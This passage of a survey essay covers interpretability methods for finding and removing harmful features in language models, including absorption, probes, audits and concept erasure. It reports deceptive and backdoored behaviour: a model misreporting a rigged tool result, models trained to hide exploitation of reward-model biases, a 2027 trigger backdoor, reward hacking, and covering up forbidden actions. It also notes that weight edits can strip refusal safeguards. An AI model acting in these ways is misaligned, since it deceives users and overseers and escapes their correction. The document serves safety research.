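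Item 1085 also represented "starts with S", which was item 6510's role. Its direction lined up with "starts with S" only about a fifth as closely as item 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had little effect. They call this feature absorption because the specific item has absorbed part of the general one.

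The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this result. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the activation for the token "short" is s + t. A dictionary with separate items for s and t would use both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Training can instead turn the item for t until it points along s + t. That item can then rebuild the activation exactly by itself at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. A penalty on the number of active items would also fall, from two to one. The change does not make the reconstruction of other tokens worse, because the word "short" always starts with S.

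Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the item for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such cases. They found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

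An absorbed feature is a safety problem because it looks correct on inspection. A dictionary might have one item for lying and another for lying about test results. Lying about test results is always lying, so for the same reason, training can lead the specific item to represent both. Every example a reviewer saw for the general item could involve a lie, and the label "lying" would seem correct. But the general item would not activate on lies about test results, so setting it to zero would not affect them.

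Better training reduces absorption. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, started from a design that already resists absorption and replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." to break up concepts that usually occur together. With 20 active items per token, masking raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 90.8 to 94.6 (higher means less absorption). With 80 or 160 active items, the scores were about 99 without masking, and masking lowered them slightly. Allowing more active items seems to help at least as much as masking, but reviewers then have more to read for every token. Masking also made the items somewhat better at recognising concepts in unfamiliar kinds of text, though they remained worse than probes trained directly on the activations. Google DeepMind had also found this gap.

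### Dictionaries that do not converge

None of this would matter much if ever larger dictionaries converged on one final list. Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary provides what they call canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

The first test was to move items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added item captures something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the item overlaps with existing ones, and the same information is counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers mostly sorted items by how closely their directions matched those in the other dictionary. Of the 1,536 items in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's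 reconstruction error was noticeably higher on text where that item fired.

This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but a large enough one could still be complete. The other test makes that less likely. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild them from only 2,304 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These resembled the directions in small dictionaries. So the dictionary had grown partly by combining old directions into new ones, and it's not obvious at what size this would stop.

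The breakdown is far from exact. The pieces explain about 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions, so something about Einstein is probably left over after German, electricity and the rest. Given descriptions of an item's pieces, a language model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible for most research but doesn't much help someone who needs a complete list.

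### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave several reasons to doubt an assumption behind the search for a complete list. The assumption, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, is that networks represent everything as directions and that each direction has one meaning people can understand by itself. If this were true, a long enough list would fully describe a network. Smith does think there is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many features as directions.

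One problem is the level of detail. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, triangle and square). Six items would cover them all, with two active at a time. But a large dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty by learning nine items, such as "blue square" and "red circle", with only one active at a time. The list then has no item for blue itself.

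A list of combinations quickly becomes much longer than a list of parts. With ten properties that can each take ten values, there are 100 parts and ten billion combinations. Gao has pointed out that, at the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate item for every example in its training data, and it would then pass the reconstruction test perfectly while explaining nothing.

Neither level of detail is safe to rely on. If blue is harmful, a reviewer using the list of nine has to find three separate entries, and the list may have no entry for a blue shape that was missing from the training text. If only a blue square is harmful, the list of six has separate entries for blue and square, which are each harmless. Dangerous knowledge often seems to be like the blue square, since a weapon can combine facts that are each in a textbook.

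Smith's next example is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step ten times has to track how many repetitions it has done. The program depends on the counter, but the value 7 need not correspond to anything in the input or output, so someone who collected inputs for which the counter reached 7 might find no common theme. A network could contain features like this, and a dictionary might even list them, but nobody could label them without understanding the computation around them.

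The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess player may have an explicit rule for how knights move, but if applying a rule always required another stored rule, the chain would never end. At some point the system must simply behave in the right way. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Smith applies the idea to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may select one move over another because of a search through many possible continuations. The program represents its choice explicitly, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole.

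A model could also act as if it had a goal that none of its features represents. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing in them represents that aim. A model might similarly mislead people through many small habits, and a reviewer would then find no feature for deception on the list.

The model may know some of the London boroughs missing from the 34-million-item dictionary only tacitly, without a direction for each that a larger dictionary could find. Their absence therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary was too small. As Smith points out, inferences of this kind hold only if a model must have a direction for each thing it knows.

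Smith's argument shows that a model could hide its goals this way, but not that any real model does. AlphaZero is a deliberately extreme case, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Smith was working on using dictionaries to find worrying features at the time, and the argument is only against treating a failure to find them as proof that a model is safe.

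### A complete list of neurons

The best reply is to list the network's neurons instead of the features in a learned dictionary. Cammarata contrasts studying a network's own parts with starting from a list of hypothesised features and trying to extract them all. A list of neurons is complete by construction, at least for the MLP layers. It also needs no training, so it has no reconstruction error and no sparsity penalty that could cause absorption.

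A defender of neurons can also answer much of Smith's case. If a neuron serves as a loop counter, it is on the list, and researchers can work out its role from its inputs and from what uses its output, as Tigges and colleagues try to do. Tacit knowledge has no entry of its own, but the neurons that produce the behaviour do, and someone could in principle work out what they do together.

However, even a complete list of units can miss some of their meanings, because people or AI agents write the descriptions from the cases they have seen. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role related to tornadoes. A reviewer who saw only the common cases would have an accurate description of almost everything the neuron does, but would not know about the second role. That role is harmless, but a rare role in another neuron could be harmful.

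Describing every neuron correctly would not be enough either. A full list of a chess program's instructions does not explain why it plays one move rather than another. Someone still has to work out which groups of instructions matter and what they do. Descriptions based on familiar text are also least reliable in unexpected situations, so testingthewaters proposed testing them on jailbreaks and gibberish.

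### Features that almost never fire

As with test conversations, a feature that never fires in a large sample may still fire occasionally elsewhere. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any particular model. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of inputs, and researchers check n independent samples. The chance that they never see it fire is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a feature fires at rate p, the chance of never seeing it fire in n samples falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the feature never fires in a billion samples, the researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 in a billion. That still allows up to 3,000 firings in a trillion samples.

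The bound applies to one feature that the researchers chose in advance. If they have a million silent features and want 95% confidence about all of them, np has to be about 17, and each feature could fire up to about 17,000 times in a trillion samples. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a billion tokens provide less evidence than a billion independent samples would.

The same reasoning applies to the items that never fired in Anthropic's sample of 10 million tokens. Researchers call these items dead, and the largest dictionary had about 22 million of them. Most are probably leftovers from training. But even if the tokens had been independent, the sample could not rule out a firing rate of 3 per 10 million tokens, or 300 per billion, for any one of them.

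These bounds don't cover inputs unlike the sample, such as those from an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger. Sampling more ordinary text does little to fix this.

A more promising approach is to write text that makes a feature fire instead of waiting for such text to turn up. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to do this. It takes a direction in another model's residual stream and writes a passage, and training rewards it according to how closely the passage's activations line up with that direction. Anyone can check the result by running the passage through the model the direction came from.

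For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, Feng's system activated 89% of the dictionary features held back for testing. On most of the languages and subjects tested, it did better than a search through 10 million tokens of existing text. In another test, it was more successful than searching existing text at recovering what a hidden backdoor made a model do. This is progress on rare features, but the system needs a direction to start from, so it cannot help with a feature that is missing from the list. When it fails to activate a feature, as it did for the other 11%, nobody knows whether the feature is inactive or the system failed to find the right text.

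### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, the Anthropic interpretability team that built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet announced that full decomposition was no longer its main focus. Lindsey, who wrote the announcement, acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons given for the change concern problems the company already has.

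Developers catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey's team worries that this will work less well as models reason more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations directly could help catch problems that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

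Models have also begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident, investigators need to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. They can study the activations from that one case without a list of everything else the model might think. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

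Methods that translate activations into words, such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, suit this work better than a dictionary. Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

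## Deciding which features are harmful

Before developers can remove a network's harmful features, someone has to work out what each listed feature represents and then separately judge whether it is dangerous. For example, a reviewer could be sure that a feature represents how viruses spread between people and still not know whether the model should have it.

### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers usually start by running a large collection of text through the model and recording the feature's strength on every token. They then read the few dozen passages where it is strongest. If all of those are about bridges, they label the feature "bridges".

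Nobody can describe millions of features by hand. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which language models write the descriptions, and several ways to score their quality. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

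A model asked to label a feature will usually produce a label, even if the passages that activate the feature have little in common. Neuronpedia shows the reasoning of a model that tried to label a feature from Google's Gemma. The feature activated strongly on "of", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak", in phrases such as "of study", "Q:", "Shooting" and "Pak Tong". One explanation in the model's reasoning was that the feature detects the beginnings of common phrases, names or grammatical structures, which would cover a large share of English. A reviewer looking for harmful features would probably skip one with a label like that, whatever the feature did.

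The passages that activate a feature most strongly are also a tiny sample of the passages it fires on. If a feature fires on a million passages and a reviewer reads the top 20, the reviewer has seen 0.002% of them, and none where the feature fires weakly.

Looking at what a feature does to the output can correct some of these mistakes. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description covers when it fires and does not mention John. The output is also easy to misread. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and someone who translated the vector without checking the sign would get the wrong words.

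Steering has a different weakness. When Anthropic's researchers turned the scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet up to an unusually high strength, the model wrote a scam email. This shows that the feature can produce a scam email at that strength, but not that the model relies on it when writing one without steering.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model's output by switching it off, and the effect is sometimes disappointingly small. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". Some features responded very strongly to one name. The model normally scored the right name about 3.7 points above the wrong one, and switching off a matching feature reduced that gap by about 0.7 points. With fifteen such features switched off at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences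 right. The features that matched a name most exclusively tended to have weaker effects. Rewording the sentences weakened the effects much more than it changed when the features fired. This is one task in a small, old model, but it is a reason to be wary of choosing features for removal by how well they match a concept.

### Recognising deception and deceiving

A feature that represents deception could fire when a model reads a detective story or warns a user about a scam, and developers would label it "deception" based on the passages that activate it most strongly. They might give the same label to a feature that helps the model lie to its users. If they removed the first feature instead of the second, the model might get worse at spotting scams without becoming more honest.

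Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, although it had been told to report results accurately. When the researchers translated its activations into words, they found references to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, not at the tokens before it. They concluded that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

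Researchers traced which dictionary features had influenced Claude's answer. Claude had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and that result influenced its answer more than the tool's output did. A reviewer who only searched the transcript for signs of deception would have found some and could easily have misidentified the cause.

To show that a feature contributes to deception, researchers would want to see that it fires before the model deceives someone and that switching it off makes the model more honest. Both tests require examples of the model deceiving people. This work is practical for a few dozen suspicious features, but not for millions.

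### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose, as an illustration, that an automated judge reads a label for every feature in Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 340,000. Suppose also that 1,000 features are harmful and that the judge catches 95% of them. It would then flag 950 harmful features, about one in every 359 flagged, and miss the other 50.

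At five minutes per item, people could check every item in about 28,000 hours, which is roughly a year of work for 14 people. A large AI company could afford this. The bigger problem is that reviewers who read the same labels and passages as the judge will tend to make the same mistakes.

If a second judge's errors were independent of the first's, requiring both to flag a feature would cut false alarms sharply, to about 3,400, although harmful features missed would rise from 50 to about 98. But two language models reading the same misleading passages are unlikely to make independent errors. Experiments on the features themselves would provide better evidence, but they take much longer than five minutes each.

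Judging only the roughly 11.7 million items that fired in Anthropic's sample would reduce the false alarms to about 117,000 at a 1% error rate, but it would leave out about 22 million items that have no passages to base a label on. If even a small model contains a billion features, as Amodei says it might, the same error rate would produce 10 million false alarms.

Developers could also skip the checking and remove every feature the judge flags. In this example, they would remove about 358 harmless features for each harmful one.

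### Shared parts and harmful combinations

The "John" neuron contributes to an answer about a hacking tool and to an answer about the Bible, so it is relevant to harm but not harmful in itself. Labeling it correctly would not settle what to do about it, because removing it to make the model worse at hacking would also make the model a little worse at naming the Gospel's author.

Many neurons can contribute to a single fact. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on Shone and Dunlap's work, removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of 18 facts they tested. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A reviewer may therefore find a dangerous fact spread over dozens of entries for related concepts, most of which the model also uses for harmless purposes, rather than listed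 as its own entry.

Developers cannot decide which knowledge is harmful by studying the network alone. Knowing how a virus enters human cells is useful for designing vaccines and could be useful for designing weapons. Better interpretability can show developers that a model has this knowledge, but they still have to decide who should be able to get it from the model.

Unwanted tendencies seem easier to judge than the features behind them. Hardly anyone wants an assistant that misleads its users, but misleading someone involves keeping track of what they believe and choosing which facts to mention, which a good teacher also does.

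As with the blue square, harm can come from a combination of features that are each harmless. A phishing email might use a bank's style, warn of an urgent problem and include a link, but so might a genuine email from the bank. Anthropic's dictionary had an entry for scam emails, which are common, but a rarer combination probably won't have one.

Reviewing combinations in advance isn't feasible at this scale. The 34 million features form about 578 trillion pairs, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce nearly 6 trillion false alarms. Looking at one token at a time is more manageable. If 80 features are active on a token, they form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. Researchers could go through the pairs for a single sentence, but they would already need a reason to suspect that sentence.

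There is some evidence that a model can acquire a new behaviour by recombining existing features. In *The Pattern Holds*, Blackwell describes a language model fine-tuned on the writings of Marcus Aurelius with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights called an adapter. Most of the features specific to the adapter had no causal effect. The new style came mainly from features the original model already had, which the fine-tuned model used at different strengths, although this depended partly on the layer. Literary style is very different from deception, but if a harmful tendency arose in the same way, a reviewer who compared the feature lists from before and after training might find no new feature that explained it.

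### Starting from a suspicion

Developers can avoid most of the sorting problem if they already know what they are looking for. They collect examples with and without the behaviour, record the model's activations on them and train a probe, usually a linear one, to tell them apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the behaviour if the total is above a threshold. Training it requires labelled examples, but no dictionary or feature labels.

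In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared linear probes with dictionary items for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes were nearly perfect, including on kinds of prompt not in their training data. The best single dictionary item did much worse. Classifiers that combined a moderate number of items could match the probes on familiar kinds of prompt but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

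This is a bad result for the plan to remove features by their labels. Harmful intent is one of the first concepts a safety reviewer would look up, but no single feature on the list captured it well, even though the model's activations clearly contained the information.

Anthropic reported a milder version of the same finding in 2024, for classifiers that detect prompts about biological weapons. Classifiers trained on dictionary features had advantages in a few situations, but those trained on raw activations were a strong alternative and simpler to build. Anthropic suggested that raw activations may be better when accuracy matters most.

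Probes also add almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built probes that detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that would save running a second model with 2 billion.

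The same approach works for at least one tendency, reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that can detect it in real time.

Lists are more useful when nobody has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested this with neurons in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given topic, using the passages that made them fire, their automated descriptions and a translation of each neuron's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the models about as well as trained methods did. A developer with a new concern and no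 labelled examples could therefore start with neurons and train a probe later.

All of these detectors need someone to name the problem first.

### A blind audit of fine-tuned models

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help an auditor who does not know what to look for. The figures here come from 新智元. The researchers collected 68 LoRA adapters, 63 from public sources and five they trained themselves. Fifty-eight of the adapters gave a model some hidden behaviour, and the other 10 were clean controls.

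The hidden behaviours varied a lot. Some models had learned false facts, some exploited flaws in how they were scored, and some assumed that the user was a particular gender. Others hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied correct guesses. One model had a backdoor and would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027.

The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each model and no information about the model's training. It audited each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, or 174 times per set.

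| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions that fine-tuning had changed | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the backdoor behaviour never appeared in the outputs. With neuron readings, the auditor still identified it in all three attempts.

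Steering accounts for 21 of the 35 percentage points gained, and it needs no list of neurons or features. The neuron readings added the other 14 points, or about 24 more correct audits out of 174. The improvement is substantial, but a quarter of the audits still failed. The percentages cover only the altered models, so they leave out any false alarms on the 10 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of how each model had been trained.

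The method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This greatly narrows the search, because the auditor can concentrate on what changed. It seems to work because fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons for jobs they already had, so their old descriptions still apply. A developer checking a late round of training usually has the earlier version to compare with. But if a harmful tendency developed gradually during the main training run, there may be no version without it.

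### Describing activations without a list

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. One copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The method does not need an original model for comparison or a fixed list of features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages. They trained the verbaliser to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into activations. The reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the original activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the figure to 60 to 80%.

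That reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method has already helped explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They probably would not have thought to search a list of features for this.

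The researchers also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. They had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that supposedly exist in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

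Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the new tool and no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without it they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their dictionaries had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model's biases, so an auditor reading the feature labels would find several of the biases without learning what caused them.

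A success rate of 12 to 15% is still low. When auditors could search the text used in the model's first stage of training, they often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the new tool added nothing. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a motive is absent.

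The descriptions are often wrong about details. One included the false claim that a prompt contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims about prompts with the prompts themselves and found that broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. They have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking, so they look for support from other methods before trusting those claims.

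Compute also limits the method. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. Probes are far better suited to monitoring every conversation.

A description is also just text, so it gives developers nothing to remove from the model. The reconstructor can partly solve this by turning text back into a direction. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet, and its activations indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions into directions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. When they added it strongly enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the intended change worked only about half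 the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

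## Removing a feature and measuring the side effects

Once developers decide that a feature is harmful, they can remove it in several ways. Some methods only change the activations while the model runs, so developers can stop at any time and get the original model back. The most permanent methods change the weights.

### Switching a feature off while the model runs

Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the encoder on an activation x, set the strength of item i to zero and run the decoder. Doing only this would also throw away the reconstruction error, so they usually add the error back. The other terms then cancel, and the new activation is

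x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ

where fᵢ is the item's strength and dᵢ is its direction. Clamping holds the strength at a chosen value v instead:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero (v = 0). Some researchers instead clamp it to its average strength, because zero can be an unusual value for a feature that is nearly always on.

Ablation's main advantage is that it changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. It is also easy to undo, and developers can apply it selectively, for instance by switching off a virology feature for the general public but leaving it on for a vaccine laboratory.

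However, ablation works only when the encoder detects the feature. Where absorption keeps an item from activating, ablating that item does nothing. Adding the reconstruction error back also restores whatever the dictionary missed, which may include part of the harmful concept. Leaving the error out would avoid this but would make the whole model worse. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the ablation.

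### Projecting out a direction

Projection removes everything along a direction, whatever put it there. If d is a direction of length 1, then x·d measures how far the activation extends along it, and the operation is

x′ = x − (x·d)d

After projection, x′·d is zero on every input. Projection doesn't need an encoder, so it can't fail because an encoder missed something. It can also handle some cases of absorption. For example, projecting out the "starts with S" direction would also have removed the part that the item for "short" had absorbed.

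The drawback is that projection also removes part of every other feature that overlaps with d. In the pentagon, the damage is severe. Put feature 1's arrow at 0 degrees and the others at 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Projecting out feature 1 leaves only the part of each arrow that is at right angles to it:

| Feature | Angle | Length left | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72° | 0.95 | up |
| 3 | 144° | 0.59 | up |
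| 4 | 216° | 0.59 | down |
| 5 | 288° | 0.95 | down |

After the projection, feature 3 at full strength gives exactly the same activation as feature 2 at 62% strength, so the later parts of the network respond identically to both. When only feature 3 is present, at full strength, the toy network's reading for feature 3 falls from 1 to 0.35, and its reading for feature 2, which is absent, rises from 0.31 to 0.56 (leaving out the offset b).

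Ablation does much better here, provided the encoder is right. If feature 3 alone is present, feature 1 has a strength of zero and ablating it changes nothing. But if features 2 and 5 are both present at full strength, interference makes the pair look like a weaker feature 1. The sparsity penalty favours describing this as feature 1 alone, and ablating feature 1 would then erase both features 2 and 5.

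A large model has far more dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so projecting out one direction removes, on average, 1/4,096 (about 0.02%) of the squared length of a feature that points in a random direction. The remaining features also stay almost as easy to tell apart as before.

The side effects grow with the number of directions removed. Projecting 1,000 independent directions out of a 4,096-dimensional space removes about 24% of a random feature's squared length, leaving 87% of its length. The typical overlap between two random features (the cosine of the angle between them) rises from about 0.016 to 0.018. A network might well still work after this change. But if only one in 10,000 of the 34 million items in Anthropic's largest dictionary were harmful, that would be 3,400 directions, and projecting them all out of a space this size would remove 83% of a random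 feature's squared length.

Features for related concepts often point in similar directions. Suppose that a feature for making viruses more dangerous has a cosine of 0.6 with a feature for designing vaccines. Projecting out the first would remove 36% of the second's squared length, however many dimensions the space has. Side effects are therefore likely to be worst for harmless knowledge closely related to what the developers want to remove.

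Ablation avoids most of this accumulation because only a few features are active on any token. Ablating 1,000 features does not change an activation in which none of them is present.

### Linear concept erasure

Developers may not know which direction represents a concept, or whether one direction is enough. If they have labelled examples, they can instead remove the concept in a way that guarantees no linear classifier can detect it afterwards. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows what this requires and how to do it with the smallest possible change.

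It has been proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept exactly when the groups the concept distinguishes all have the same average activation. Suppose the groups are texts by men and texts by women. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so if the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. Individual scores can still vary, but under the usual (convex) measures of error, this variation cannot reduce the classifier's average error. The classifier therefore can't do better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer.

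LEACE removes the difference between the averages. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The fraction is a single number that sets how much of δ to subtract.

For example, suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, x₁ and x₂, which both average zero and have variances of 9 and 1. The group averages differ by δ = (1, 1). Ordinary projection along δ subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2 from both numbers, whereas LEACE subtracts 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ from both. Both methods make the group averages equal, but the average squared change is 5 for projection and 1.8 for LEACE. LEACE makes a smaller change because the amount it subtracts depends mostly on x₂, which varies less than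 x₁.

The guarantee holds exactly for the data that the developers used to calculate the averages, but only approximately for new data. It also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure some number is always 0 for one group, and is −1 or +1 equally often for the other. Both groups average zero, so no linear classifier can use this number to tell them apart. But a gated neuron that reads it through both g and u would have an activation of 0 for the first group and about 0.27 or 0.73 for the second. A language model has many such neurons, so it might still use a concept that LEACE has erased. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They point out that networks seem to represent many features linearly, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary.

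The third limit concerns concepts that tend to occur together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied hospitals that share the activations of image models instead of chest X-rays. Recipients should be able to use the activations to detect a collapsed lung, but not to learn whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

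A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. After erasure, some number in the activation has these averages:

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0 |

The average score is 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for patients without one, so the guarantee holds. But anyone who knows the diagnoses can see that scores are 0.6 lower for patients with a tube than for patients with the same diagnosis and no tube.

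He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. When a task and a sensitive attribute are associated, no method can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the task. Their proposed variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, but the activations still reveal whatever the diagnosis reveals about chest tubes.

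Dangerous knowledge raises the same problem. Questions about making viruses more dangerous are nearly always about virology. If a developer erased the concept of making viruses more dangerous from activations collected on general text, they would therefore also erase much of what distinguishes virology from other subjects. Comparing dangerous virology questions only with harmless ones would be more precise, but the developer would need labelled examples of both.

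### Editing the weights

The operations described so far need extra code that runs with the model. To remove something permanently, developers can change the weights. This is simplest for a neuron, because replacing its output vector w with zeros removes its contribution on every input.

Developers can also build projection into the weights. If a matrix M writes to the residual stream, they replace it with

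M′ = M − d(dᵀM)

which has the same effect as projecting d out of everything that M writes. If they do this to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into the first activation, and to any offsets, the stream never contains anything along d.

The edited model runs at the same speed as the original, and developers can publish its weights without relying on users to run an extra step. However, the edit applies to every user, so the vaccine laboratory would lose the virology feature too. Features from a sparse autoencoder are also harder to edit in this way, because they don't correspond to particular weights in the model. Anyone who has the weights can also use the same operations to remove a model's safeguards, by editing the features that make it refuse harmful requests.

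### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) reports one of the clearest successes of feature removal. The researchers wanted to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on the wrong thing, using only the misleading data that had caused the problem.

One experiment trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender and ignoring the person's job. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse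 for women) 87.4% of the time.

In their method, SHIFT, the researchers first used sparse autoencoders to find the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the misleading data, which gave a circuit of 67 features. They then inspected each feature by hand, reading the passages that activated it most strongly and checking which tokens became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, including one that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier on the same misleading data.

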